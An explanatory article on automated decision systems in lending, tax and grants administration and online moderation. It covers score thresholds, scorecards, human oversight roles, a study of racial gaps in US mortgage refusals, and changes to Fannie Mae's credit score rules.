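# Automated decisions in lending, surveillance and online services, and who controls their policies

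## What is an automated decision system, and how does it carry an institution's policy?

An automated decision system is software that turns data about a case into an action, or into a recommendation that staff normally follow. Banks, tax offices, police forces and online platforms use such systems to apply one policy to thousands or millions of cases. A policy here is the institution's rule for which cases get which action. It may be set out in a document, program code or the settings of a statistical model. The software need not involve artificial intelligence. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU bodies handle personal data, also applies the term to programs that follow fixed, predefined rules.

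Dutch student finance is an early example from lending. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how the Netherlands handled student grants and loans after a new law of 1986. Clerks typed in students' application forms, and the computer worked out the decision and printed it. A person assessed the application only if the student objected. The paper also describes a Dutch system for speeding fines that began in 1990. A roadside camera photographed the number plate, police staff entered the data, and computers at a central collection agency issued the fine without anyone judging the case. Online services automate similar decisions about what their users post. When someone uploads a picture to a social network, software may estimate the chance that it breaks a rule and remove it before any employee has seen it.

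### From data to action

All of these systems start from data, such as an applicant's income, debts and repayment record for a lender, or a speed and number plate for a speed camera. Much of the data comes from elsewhere. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) found in *Automated Discretion* that most of the inputs for Dutch child benefit and income tax were by-products of other organisations' work. The receiving agencies usually accepted these inputs without checking their substance and expected citizens to spot the mistakes. Even when someone spotted a mistake, correcting it could be awkward. If a withdrawn decision remained in the database as a code, staff could only attach a note to the code, not delete it.

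Rules or a model then process the data. Rules are conditions that people write down, such as a fixed fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit. A model is a formula that software fits to past cases, such as loans that earlier customers did or did not repay. It gives each new case a numerical score, such as the estimated chance of default or the similarity of two faces. The threshold is the score at which the action changes, from approval to refusal or from no alert to an alert. A system built only on rules can work without a score. The speed camera doesn't need one because it compares a measurement with a legal limit and estimates nothing.

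The action is the step that affects the person, such as a payment into an account, a fine in the post or the deletion of a picture. In ordinary speech, people often don't distinguish the steps before it, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In lending, "seven per cent chance of default" is a prediction, "refuse" on a loan officer's screen is a recommendation, the bank's refusal is the decision, and the letter to the applicant is the execution. The legal boundary is less clear. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on how people take part in automated systems, notes that the EU's Court of Justice held in the *SCHUFA* case that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

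Most systems send some unclear cases to a person (a referral), and some allow that person to depart from the system's recommendation (an override). In 2014 computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit cases, according to Zouridis and colleagues. Civil servants handled the rest, either because the system had marked the case as a possible fraud or because the family had ties abroad and the databases lacked the facts. Computers also settled about 90% of the 11 million tax returns a year, leaving roughly 1.1 million for officials. Those returns were selected by fraud-risk rules in the software, so which cases a person reviewed was also a matter of policy.

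### Where prediction stops and policy starts

A model that estimates the chance of default does not settle who gets a loan. Somebody still has to pick the threshold, and simple arithmetic shows what goes into that choice. Let p be the chance that an applicant defaults. If the applicant repays, the lender earns a gain; if not, it suffers a loss. On average a loan is worth making as long as

(1 − p) × gain > p × loss.

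Multiplying out the left side and moving the terms with p to the right gives gain > p × (gain + loss). The lender should therefore approve every applicant whose p lies below

p* = gain / (gain + loss).

If a lender gains 300 on a loan that the customer repays and loses 2,700 on one that goes bad, the threshold p* is 300 / 3,000, or 10%. If the lender's own borrowing costs then rise and the gain on a good loan falls to 150, the threshold drops to 150 / 2,850, or about 5.3%. The lender now refuses applicants with an estimated risk between 5.3% and 10%, whom it would have approved a month earlier, even though neither their finances nor the model has changed.

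Of 1,000 applicants with an estimated 7% risk of default, 930 will repay and 70 will default if the estimate is right. At the old gain, the lender earns 279,000 from those who repay and loses 189,000 on those who default, for a profit of 90,000. At the new gain, it earns only 139,500 from those who repay and loses 49,500 overall. Refusing all 1,000 avoids that loss but turns away 930 people who would have repaid.

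This simplified lender cares only about average profit, and it earns a fixed sum on each customer who repays and loses a fixed sum on each who defaults. The calculation also requires p to be accurate. If 12% of people with a score of 7% default, the lender loses an average of 60 on each of them even at the old gain. A better model would fix that error, but no improvement to the model would help the applicants whom the lower gain shut out. An auditor who checked only the scores' accuracy would find nothing wrong and miss the change.

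The same reasoning carries over to decisions without a price tag. A platform that removes posts once the chance of a violation passes 90% is acting as if one wrongful removal were nine times as bad as one violation left standing, whether or not anybody there ever put it that way. (This works only where the score is a probability. The similarity of two faces is not one, and its threshold needs separate testing.)

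### Four powers over a policy

Control of a policy involves four powers: to set it, change it, inspect it and stop it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, including the ability to set new goals later. It adds that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. This matters here because different parties often hold the four powers. A bank's managers may set the threshold while only a software supplier can change the model, and a regulator may have the right to see both but no authority to alter either.

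The Dutch student finance system shows such a division. Parliament passed the law, but the people who built the software had to turn its provisions on travel expenses into an algorithm, and they settled on one reading. An administrative court later rejected that reading. In Britain in 2020, the exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

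Even the institution that runs a system may be unable to inspect its rules. In the child benefit and tax systems that Zouridis and colleagues describe, years of additions had buried the decision rules so deeply in old software that the agencies' own IT experts could not isolate them. Such an agency has the formal right to change its policy but only partly knows what it would be changing. Stopping a system is also difficult when other systems depend on its output. The Dutch tax office's figure for a person's income goes into a national database that other agencies use to calculate means-tested payments, so a halt at the tax office can delay their work.

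### Where the people stand

Human oversight can mean three different jobs. In the first, usually called human-in-the-loop, a person approves each decision before it goes out. In the second, human-on-the-loop, a person watches as the system issues decisions and steps in if something looks wrong. In the third, human-in-command, a person sets the aims and reviews totals such as approval rates and complaints, but may never see a single case. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* accept all three as forms of oversight. Human-in-the-loop is the most demanding because it requires the ability to intervene in every decision cycle, which *Human Agency and Oversight* describes as in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". Under the same paper's definitions, the person in command also decides when and how to use the system.

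Institutions use these labels loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* uses a stricter definition, in which a person is on the loop if the system produces decisions by default and that person can prevent, modify or override them. One way to apply this is to consider what happens when the reviewer is absent. The reviewer is in the loop if applications then go unanswered, and on the loop at most if the system keeps sending refusals.

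*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring, deciding and intervening, so oversight involves more than being able to stop a system. The paper treats overseeing as a role that one person can combine with other roles. Its example is a radiologist who overrules a diagnostic system's wrong reading and also reports the pattern of errors to those responsible for the system. Similarly, a loan officer can override a refusal, which helps one applicant, and can also report that good applicants keep failing on the same rule, which may lead to a change in the policy itself.

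"Loop" may be too strong a word, however. *Humanwashing* (2026) objects that a control loop, such as one that steers a robot, needs a return path, and that decision systems lack one because their data comes from many sources and the outcome is not routinely reported back to each. This is only partly true of lending, since a bank learns which of its borrowers default. But it never learns what the people it refused would have done, so the 930 good customers in the example above do not appear in its repayment records.

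### From officials to designers

Bovens and Zouridis give the standard account of how discretion, the freedom to judge a case on its merits, moved from one group of people to another. They begin with "street-level" officials, the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for public employees who deal with citizens face to face and have substantial discretion. The old Dutch student grants office employed many of them. Officials phoned students to ask how they were getting on. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded he could pay for his own education.

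That office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Automating one step forced the office to standardise the steps before it, which left officials less discretion. By the early 1980s they could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. Bovens and Zouridis call this stage the "screen-level" bureaucracy, and the 1986 law made it official. In the "system-level" bureaucracy that followed, students entered their own data, and the remaining staff built software, managed the process or answered questions and complaints.

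On this account, discretion moves to system designers, legal specialists and IT staff who never meet an applicant. They decide what a vague term in the law means, which definition of income to use and which databases to connect, and each choice applies to everybody at once. Bovens and Zouridis see some benefit in this shift. Software doesn't judge applicants on informal observations, such as whether they arrived by car, and they cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system fully supported them. But they worry about rigidity and about designers who answer to nobody in particular. For example, a Dutch prosecutor could once reduce a speeding fine if a traffic sign had been missing, but the law no longer allowed this under the automated system.

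Later research partly supports this account. Zouridis and colleagues report that the shift has gone further, with software developers proposing their own new applications and data analysts deciding which patterns deserve attention. But they also cite a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that front-line staff kept some freedom of interpretation and that computerisation had hidden it. An official who cannot change the decision may still choose how to enter the facts. Ministers and senior managers also formally approve every new application, so designers are largely limited to proposing applications and filling in detail. The original argument concerned large agencies that apply detailed legislation. A lender or a platform writes much of its policy itself, so outsiders have less public text to check the software against.

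### Effectively automated services

A service can be "effectively automated" even when people staff it. Its staff could deviate from the prescribed course, but they seldom do because deviating makes trouble for them. A supermarket cashier, for example, is free in principle to do many things at the till, but for most purposes a customer could treat the cashier as a machine. How closely a service resembles a machine depends on what is at stake, how much trouble a deviation causes the person who makes it, and how many people would have to act together to change the result. A loan officer might need a written justification and a second signature to override a refusal, and have to answer for the loan if it goes bad. The officer can avoid all of this by following the decision on the screen.

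In the early 1980s, Dutch grants officials remained formally responsible for every assessment, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's answer. The EDPS calls human decisions influenced by a system's recommendations "quasi-automation". It proposes that where staff rely heavily on the output, the institution should treat the system as if it were operating on its own.

Calling a service effectively automated does not specify what its policy is or what deters people from deviating from it. Nor does a low override rate prove that the reviewers are idle, since a good system gives them little to correct. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* argues that a reviewer's vigilance matters even if they rarely intervene, provided they *would have* stopped a faulty decision. When the system's recommendations are correct, a vigilant reviewer and one who approves everything produce the same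 records, so it takes a wrong recommendation to tell them apart.

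## How does a computer approve or refuse a loan?

A lender's computer approves or refuses a loan after a series of checks, most of which take seconds. Suppose a woman applies online for a personal loan and enters her name, address, income and employer. The lender's software compares these details with identity documents and other records to check that she exists and isn't using someone else's name. It then orders her file from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of loans, card balances and missed payments from many lenders and sells them, usually with its own credit score.

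The computer next applies knock-out rules, which are fixed conditions for refusing an application whatever its score. For example, a lender may refuse anyone who has a current bankruptcy or asks for more than the product's maximum. The law requires some of these rules, and the lender chooses the rest.

If she passes, a model scores the application and the software compares the score with a threshold. Some lenders use two thresholds, with unclear cases falling between them. Banks in Germany work this way, according to *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), an article from HIIG, a German research institute that studies the internet and society. The bank's own model takes in the credit bureau's score and returns green, yellow or red. Green means approval, red means refusal, and yellow sends the case to a risk analyst, who makes the final decision. The width of the yellow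 band is a policy choice. If a bank narrows it, the bank needs fewer analysts, and more applicants are approved or refused without a person considering their case.

For an approved loan, the lender sets an interest rate that covers its expected losses, its own borrowing costs and a profit. The rate can also affect whether the loan is approved, because a higher rate means the lender earns more from customers who repay. If the lender in the earlier example charged enough to raise its gain on a good loan from 300 to 500, it could accept a default risk of 15.6% instead of 10%, provided that the higher payments did not cause more defaults.

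The approval usually depends on a last round of checks. Software or staff compare the applicant's stated income with pay slips or bank statements, and a mismatch can send the case to a person or undo the approval. Some lenders verify income earlier, before they quote a rate.

### How a scorecard turns a file into points

A scorecard is a table that assigns points to facts about an applicant. The lender adds up the applicant's points to get a score. It uses its past loans to estimate how many points each fact should get, as the following invented example shows.

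A lender reviews 10,000 past loans. Borrowers repaid 9,000 and defaulted on 1,000, so the odds of repayment were 9 to 1. Of the 7,600 borrowers with no recent missed payment, 7,200 repaid and 400 defaulted, so their odds were 18 to 1. Of the 2,400 who had recently missed a payment, 1,800 repaid and 600 defaulted, so their odds were 3 to 1.

Lenders convert these odds to points, which can be added. They commonly choose a number of points that represents a doubling of the odds, here 20. A borrower with no missed payment then gets 20 points more than average, because 18 to 1 is twice 9 to 1. A borrower with a missed payment gets 32 fewer than average, because 3 to 1 is a third of 9 to 1 and 20 × log₂(1/3) is about −32. The two borrowers are 52 points apart.

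The lender can't repeat this for every fact separately and add the results. People who miss payments also tend to have high card balances, so it would penalise the same trouble twice. Instead it fits all the facts together, typically by logistic regression, a statistical method that assumes

ln(odds of repayment) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x stands for a fact, such as 1 for "no missed payment" and 0 otherwise. The software searches for the values of a and b that would have made the recorded repayments and defaults most probable. Multiplying each b by 20 / ln 2, or about 28.9, turns it into points. In the joint fit, the difference for missed payments might shrink from 52 points to 40, as in this scorecard:

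| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting points for everybody | 150 |
| Missed payments in the last two years | none: 40; one or more: 0 |
| Share of card limits in use | under 30%: 30; 30–70%: 15; over 70%: 0 |
| Length of credit history | over 5 years: 15; 2–5 years: 5; under 2 years: 0 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | under 35%: 20; 35% or more: 0 |

With these starting points, a score of 200 corresponds to repayment odds of 9 to 1. The odds double with every 20 additional points, so for any score S they are 9 × 2^((S − 200)/20).

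Suppose the woman has missed no payments, uses half of her card limit, has a three-year credit history and would spend 40% of her income on debt. She scores 150 + 40 + 15 + 5 + 0 = 210. Her odds of repayment are about 12.7 to 1, which is a 7.3% chance of default. A lender with a threshold of 10% approves everyone above 200 points, so she gets the loan. If the threshold falls to 5.3%, as in the earlier example, the cut-off rises to 220 and she doesn't. If she had paid her card balance down to below 30% of the limit, she would have scored 225 and been approved at either threshold. If she had instead missed one payment, she would have scored 170, with a 24% chance of default.

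Anyone who has the table can redo this sum and see which fact led to the applicant's refusal. A table this simple is also somewhat crude. It deducts 40 points for a missed payment whether the applicant has borrowed for two years or twenty, although a missed payment may mean different things in the two cases. Machine-learning models, such as large collections of decision trees, can pick up such combinations from hundreds of inputs, but they can't be written out as a short table.

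### Fixed rules, machine learning and the share of loans without a person

In the lending that HIIG studied, fixed if-then rules are still the most common method, and systems that learn from new data are not yet widely used. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a broader survey, suggests more activity, with credit risk modelling at 54% and fraud detection at 58% among uses of AI in risk and compliance. The two findings are compatible because the survey covers financial firms worldwide and counts pilots. A bank can also use machine learning to forecast losses on its existing loans while a scorecard decides on new ones.

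Upstart, at the other end, is a US company that runs an online marketplace where banks, credit unions and investors fund loans. Its models estimate each loan's risk, and it also uses AI to verify income and identity and to detect fraud. In its report for the second quarter of 2026, Upstart said 91% of loans were "fully automated" in the first half of the year, down from 92% a year earlier. It arranged about 983,000 loans in those six months, including withdrawals from a credit line, which the 91% figure excludes.

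The 91% is a share of loans made, not of applications. Only 19.2% of rate requests in that period led to a loan. The measure excludes the rest, which came from people whom the system turned down or who did not take up an offer. Software probably handles most of the refusals too, but the figure is not evidence of that. For personal loans, "fully automated" means that no Upstart employee had to act between the first rate request and the payment of the money. For car loans and home equity credit lines, it covers only the steps up to approval, partly because some local rules require a person to act before the money goes out.

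Upstart says machine learning lets it approve more people. Its *2025 Access to Credit Report* compares its model with a traditional seven-input model and finds that Upstart's approves 41% more applicants at annual rates 33% lower. Upstart built the traditional model itself and trained it on loans from its own platform, so the comparison doesn't show how a competing bank would have treated the same people. Upstart also expects investors to earn less than the target returns on loans it arranged from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2024, and in the last quarter of 2024, while later loans are on course to meet their targets. It attributes the recovery to better models, more cautious lending and a steadier economy.

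Central-bank surveys cover many more firms but do not count loans. The latest is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), run with Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. About 100 firms completed the survey, and their answers were self-reported. According to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, 80% of the firms used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, and 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. In the 2024 survey of 118 firms, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% involved fully autonomous decisions, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

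The two figures of 2% do not mean that people decide the other 98% of British loans. One use of AI may process ten applications or a million, and a scorecard with fixed cut-offs may not count as AI, even if it refuses applicants without human supervision.

### The software behind US mortgages

Mortgages go through the same steps as personal loans but involve more paperwork and more people. The US market is unusually easy to study because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act makes most lenders report what they did with each application. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) uses these reports to compare lenders' decisions with the recommendations of automated underwriting systems, the programs that assess a mortgage against a loan programme's risk and eligibility rules. An earlier working-paper version (2024) also explains how these systems work.

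About four in five US mortgages belong to a government-related programme. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies under federal control, buy mortgages from lenders. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures loans, mainly to people with small down payments and lower credit scores, and the Veterans Administration guarantees loans to military families. The main underwriting systems are Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter, Freddie Mac's Loan Product Advisor and the FHA's TOTAL scorecard.

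A borrower first contacts a lender or broker, who checks the borrower's credit score and asks about income and savings. People with weak figures may give up at this point. Those who continue submit a formal application with pay slips, tax returns and account statements. The loan officer helps complete the application but does not decide whether to approve it. The data goes into an automated underwriting system, and the documents go to a separate underwriting department.

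Desktop Underwriter is the most widely used of the three. Fannie Mae keeps the algorithm secret but publishes the list of factors it considers. The system looks at the borrower's credit file for the length of their credit history, late payments, foreclosures, debts in collection, the share of card limits in use, and recent credit inquiries. It also considers factors from the rest of the application, including the size of the loan relative to the home's value, the borrower's cash reserves, debt payments relative to income, the type of property and the terms of the loan. Freddie Mac's and the FHA's systems consider similar factors. None of the three may use race, ethnicity or stand-ins for them such as the postcode, and the Federal Housing Finance Agency reviews Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems every quarter for compliance with fair-lending law.

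The system reports separately whether the risk is low enough to recommend approval and whether the loan is eligible for the programme, which depends on conditions such as the maximum loan size. An application must pass both tests, so a borrower with perfect credit can still fail by asking for too large a loan.

An underwriter at the lender makes the final decision and doesn't have to follow the system's recommendation. The underwriter may refuse a loan that the system recommended, for example because the applicant can't document the stated income or because the home is worth less than expected. The underwriter may also approve a loan that the system did not recommend if the applicant has a good explanation for a problem in the credit file.

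Lenders also add requirements of their own, known as overlays. Even when a government programme covers most of the loss on a default, a lender that made a mistake in the paperwork may have to buy the loan back or face a lawsuit, so it has reason to avoid borrowers who are likely to default. The programmes' software also shapes decisions on loans that lenders don't intend to sell through a programme. Of the mortgages that lenders kept on their own books, 77% had gone through one of these systems.

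### Comparing nearly 9 million decisions with the computer's advice

In 2018, new reporting rules began requiring lenders to disclose each applicant's credit score, debt burden and loan-to-value ratio, along with the underwriting system's recommendation. Bhutta and colleagues used the confidential version of the data for 2018 and 2019, keeping only applications for standard 30-year fixed-rate mortgages that had gone through one of the three main systems. This left 8,975,213 applications, including 676,171 from Black applicants and 5,546,031 from White applicants.

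Lenders refused 18% of the Black applicants and 8% of the White applicants. The systems, which have no information on race, withheld a positive recommendation from 14% and 5%, respectively. So most of the gap would have remained if every lender had followed the systems' recommendations. Lenders were stricter than the systems with every group, refusing 10% of all applicants while the systems would have refused 6%.

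The economists looked for disparate treatment, which means treating people with the same risk factors differently because of their race. They measured how much of the gap in refusal rates remains between applicants who are alike in other respects. They first compared applicants who had received the same recommendation from the system. Then they also controlled for credit score, loan-to-value ratio, debt burden, income, loan amount, whether there was a co-applicant, county, month and lender. The table shows the difference from White applicants' refusal rate in percentage points.

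| Comparison | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Same system recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| All controls | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

A well-known 1990s study of Boston lenders by Alicia Munnell and colleagues found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants after similar controls. Part of the remaining 2 points arises when lenders override the computer's recommendation. They were more likely to refuse minority applicants it had recommended approving, and more likely to approve White applicants it had recommended refusing.

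This could be discrimination, or it could reflect facts that underwriters saw and the economists did not, such as cash reserves. The systems' recommendations help distinguish the two, since the systems use some of these facts and ignore race. Among applicants who looked the same in the data, Black applicants were still 1.5 points less likely to get a positive recommendation, so they must on average have been weaker on something missing from the data. The difference was close to zero for Hispanic and Asian applicants, so their remaining gaps must come from facts that the systems don't consider or from how lenders treated them.

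Bhutta and colleagues also compared the 100 largest lenders. They measured each lender's strictness by how often it refused White applicants with given risk factors, so that bias against minorities could not affect the measure. Stricter lenders had wider racial gaps, with correlations of 0.63 for Black, 0.5 for Hispanic and 0.65 for Asian applicants. The unexplained Black–White gap was 0.7 points in the least strict third of lenders and 3.8 points in the strictest third. As far as the data show, strict lenders did not attract riskier applicants. One would expect this pattern if lenders apply tough overlays to everybody and minority applicants fail them more often, but it doesn't rule out that strict lenders are also more biased.

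The overlays seem to reduce risk. In a smaller sample of 48 lenders, those with stricter standards had fewer loans that fell 60 days behind within a year, even among borrowers with similar credit scores and debts. But the economists could not match the repayment data to individual applications, so they could not check whether this pattern held for each racial group.

They also checked whether the gap was wider where they expected more discrimination. The unexplained Black–White gap was almost twice as wide at online lenders, at 3.9 points against 2.0, even though borrowers there have little or no personal contact with staff. If prejudiced staff caused the gap, it should be narrower at those lenders. The gap was no wider in counties dominated by a few large lenders, which could better afford to discriminate. It was slightly wider in areas with more racist Google searches, but so was the gap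 in the computers' recommendations, which suggests that applicants' finances differed more in those areas.

Lenders often attributed the unexplained refusals to incomplete applications or information they could not verify, especially with Asian and Hispanic applicants. In a separate survey of people who did get a mortgage, Black borrowers were more likely than similar White borrowers to report a delayed closing, and far more likely to have had to redo paperwork. So lenders may be giving some applicants less help with their files, and a weaker file can fail a check that is the same for everyone. The study found no consistent sign that lenders discouraged minorities from applying or understated their incomes.

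Bhutta and colleagues conclude that differential treatment plays a smaller role in mortgage refusals than earlier research suggested. The evidence supports this well for Black applicants but less well for Hispanic and Asian applicants, because the check against the computers' recommendations found almost no hidden difference in risk for those two groups.

### What equal treatment leaves out

The study doesn't test for disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Controlling for the system's recommendation cuts the gap from 9.1 to 4.3 points, and the difference counts as explained whether or not the rules behind the recommendation are justified. If Desktop Underwriter gave too much weight to some factor on which Black applicants tend to do worse, the resulting refusals would count as explained. Refusals caused by unjustified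 overlays would be hidden in the same way. Bhutta and colleagues raise the possibility that these extra standards are not entirely justified when the government takes most of the credit risk, although strict lenders' better repayment record would help them in court.

The sample leaves out applications that borrowers withdrew or never completed, which may hide some effects of poor service. It also leaves out the roughly one in ten applications that did not go through one of the three main systems. With those included, the raw Black–White gap is nearly 12 points, but the gap after controls stays similar. The study also takes credit scores as given. Black applicants' scores averaged 685, compared with 726 for White applicants, and past discrimination, for example by employers, may have contributed to that difference.

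Credit scores can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit files of 50 million Americans to property and marketing records and checked how well a widely used score predicted later defaults. For rejected mortgage applicants, who had no mortgage to default on, they looked at other debts such as car loans. They measured accuracy as the chance that the score ranks a random borrower who defaults below a random one who repays. By this measure, the score was 7% to 9% less accurate for minority and low-income mortgage applicants.

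Training a separate model for each group or giving disadvantaged groups more weight barely narrowed the difference, whether the model was a logistic regression or a more advanced machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs. About half of the difference came from what the files contained. Many applicants in disadvantaged groups had thin files, with few loans or few years of history, and a better model can't supply the missing information.

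A lender that applies one threshold to everybody would pass a test for disparate treatment, but it can still turn away more good borrowers from a group whose scores are less precise. Blattner and Nelson estimate, from a model of the mortgage market, that making scores equally precise for all groups would cut the gaps in approval rates by up to half. For minority applicants, nearly half of the additional approvals would go to people whom lenders should have approved on commercial grounds alone. Making the scores equally precise would take more data about people with little credit history. Fannie Mae has since added one source of such data, rent payment history, to Desktop Underwriter.

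## Who sets the rules for automated lending?

The lender formally sets the rules for automated lending. At a bank, a credit committee of senior managers typically approves the lending policy, including the score threshold, the knock-out rules and any overlays. The committee can tighten the policy at its next meeting or stop offering a product. But the bank usually buys credit scores without seeing the full formula behind them. Another company may have written the software that runs the bank's rules, and a third may set its own conditions for buying the loan after the customer signs. Governments regulate these companies, and the US government also insures or guarantees many mortgages.

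The table shows who usually holds each of the four powers over a lending policy.

| Party | Set | Change | Inspect | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's credit committee | Thresholds, knock-out rules, overlays | Its own rules, at any time | Its own rules and results, but not the full formula of a score it buys | Its own lending |
| Score supplier | The score's formula | The formula, in new versions | The formula, but not the lender's other rules | Supply of the score |
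| Software vendor | Vendor defaults | The program or model | The program, and customers' data if the contract allows | The service |
| Buyer or guarantor of the loan | Conditions and fees for loans it accepts | The same, with notice | Files of the loans it accepts | Its purchases or guarantees |
| State | Legal limits, approved scores | Laws and orders | Any party, within its legal powers | Unlawful practices |

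A software vendor can shape a policy without writing any of it down as a rule. This has been studied in detail in hiring, where employers buy screening software much as lenders do. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied pymetrics, a company that scored job applicants on how they played a set of online games. Each employer named at least 50 current staff as good examples, and pymetrics fitted a model to distinguish them from random players in its database. The employer influenced the model mainly by choosing those employees. pymetrics designed the games, built the model and normally set the cutoff between "recommend" and "do not recommend" at a score of 0.5. An employer could ignore the recommendation, but each position attracted 2,404 applications on average, too many for staff to read.

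### What the buyer of the loan requires

In the US, Fannie Mae supplies the Desktop Underwriter system and buys loans that pass it, so a lender that runs an application through the system learns whether Fannie Mae would buy the loan.

The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026), a US non-profit organisation, calculated what share of mortgages such rules cover. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought 33% of the mortgages that Americans used to buy homes from 2018 to 2024, and another 32% went through federal loan programmes. A further 25% had no such backing, but lenders still assessed them with one of the automated systems built for those programmes. About 11% fell outside the government's lending standards.

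Lenders follow these standards so that they can sell their loans. Selling a loan gives the lender money to make new ones. A bank that sells a loan also no longer has to fund part of it with its own equity, as capital rules require for every loan it keeps.

Buyers and guarantors can tighten or loosen the standards in several ways. The FHA, for example, requires a credit score of at least 580 for its standard loan with 3.5% down. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge higher fees for low scores and small down payments, which can make a loan unaffordable even if no one refuses it. They can also adjust how much risk their software accepts.

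Pew links tight standards to a steep fall in lending to people with middling credit scores. Borrowers who scored 601 to 660 took out 1.08 million home purchase loans in 2000 and 293,000 in 2024. A drop in the number of people with middling scores explains only a little of the fall. Between 2005 and 2024, the share of adults with scores from 600 to 699 fell from 24.5% to 22.2%, while their share of mortgages fell from 35.6% to 22.3%. The figures don't separate the effect of the programmes' rules from that of the lenders' overlays, or from that of house prices, which kept some of these people from applying. The tightening also had a benefit. A study published by the housing regulator estimated that 13.5% of borrowers in 2019 would default in a crisis like that of 2007–09, compared with 18.4% of those in 1997.

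### The end of the 620 minimum

Until November 2025, Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter treated a loan as ineligible if the borrower's credit score was below 620, a rule that anyone could look up. Lenders order a score from each of the three big credit bureaus, and the system used the middle one. From September 2021, it averaged the middle scores of people who applied together. Fannie Mae's *Credit score eligibility in Desktop Underwriter (DU) for multiple borrowers* (2022) gives invented examples. José has a middle score of 619 and Ali has 693, so they pass with an average of 656, although José would have failed on his own. Mary and Abdul fail because their average is 613.

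Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025), a notice to lenders, removed this minimum for new applications created on or after 16 November 2025. A "minimum credit risk standard" based on the system's own credit risk assessment replaced it, according to Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025). Fannie Mae also dropped a minimum score of 720 for certain borrowers with seven to ten mortgaged properties. A missing score no longer means that a lender must document someone's credit history by other means. Lenders now have to do so only if no borrower on the loan has a credit account on file.

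The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Its director, Bill Pulte, called the change a "small or nothing deal for underwriting", according to Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans*. He said the old wording allowed only one company's score, and the agency wanted lenders to be able to use two.

How the software worked supports the prediction of a small effect. As of 2022, Desktop Underwriter's risk assessment analysed the borrower's credit file directly and did not use the credit score. The system checked the 620 minimum separately. Dropping the minimum could therefore help only people with scores below 620 whose files passed the analysis. There are probably few of them, because the score and the analysis use much of the same information. Freddie Mac had already removed its own minimum.

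National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update* quotes a mortgage company co-owner who expected more, predicting a big impact for people with little or no credit history. Some of them could now get a loan that Fannie Mae would buy instead of an FHA loan, whose insurance premiums can last for the life of the loan. Both predictions could come true, because the change could matter a great deal to the few people it affects while barely moving the national totals.

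Other companies can still apply the old rule. Fannie Mae lets lenders keep a 620 minimum as an overlay. The private insurers that cover loans with small down payments may also keep a minimum. Pennymac, which buys loans from other lenders, adopted the change with exceptions, according to its *Fannie Mae Minimum Credit Score Updates*. The score still affects the fees on a loan, so lenders have to order it for every borrower.

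The change also made the policy harder to inspect. An applicant with a score of 610 used to know why Desktop Underwriter had found the loan ineligible and how many points short the score was. The new standard is a level of risk set inside the software, whose algorithm is secret. If Fannie Mae tightened that standard slightly, no published number would show borrowers the change, though the regulator could still check.

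### Who decides which score counts

The Fair Isaac Corporation, a private company, developed the FICO credit score in 1989. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, recommended the score in 1995 and for many years accepted no other. Fair Isaac could set the formula and the price, and lenders that wanted to sell mortgages to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac had to pay.

However, it did not decide whether the buyers would accept a rival. Under a federal rule, Fannie Mae tests a score model and FHFA approves or rejects its use. In July 2025 Pulte announced that the two companies would accept VantageScore 4.0, from a company that the three big credit bureaus created. Fannie Mae (2026) changed its guide in April 2026 to allow this, and a trial with 50 lenders began in May. On 4 September FHFA opened the score to all lenders that sell to the two companies (Once, 2026, *FHFA opens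 VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*).

The choice of score can change what a borrower pays. Bolivar (2026) reports in *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* that an executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, a large lender, described borrowers who scored 642 on FICO and 708 on VantageScore. Lenders previously had to deduct 20 points from a VantageScore before looking up the fee, so 708 counted as 688. Since 1 October 2026 it has counted as 708, so the same borrower may pay a lower fee.

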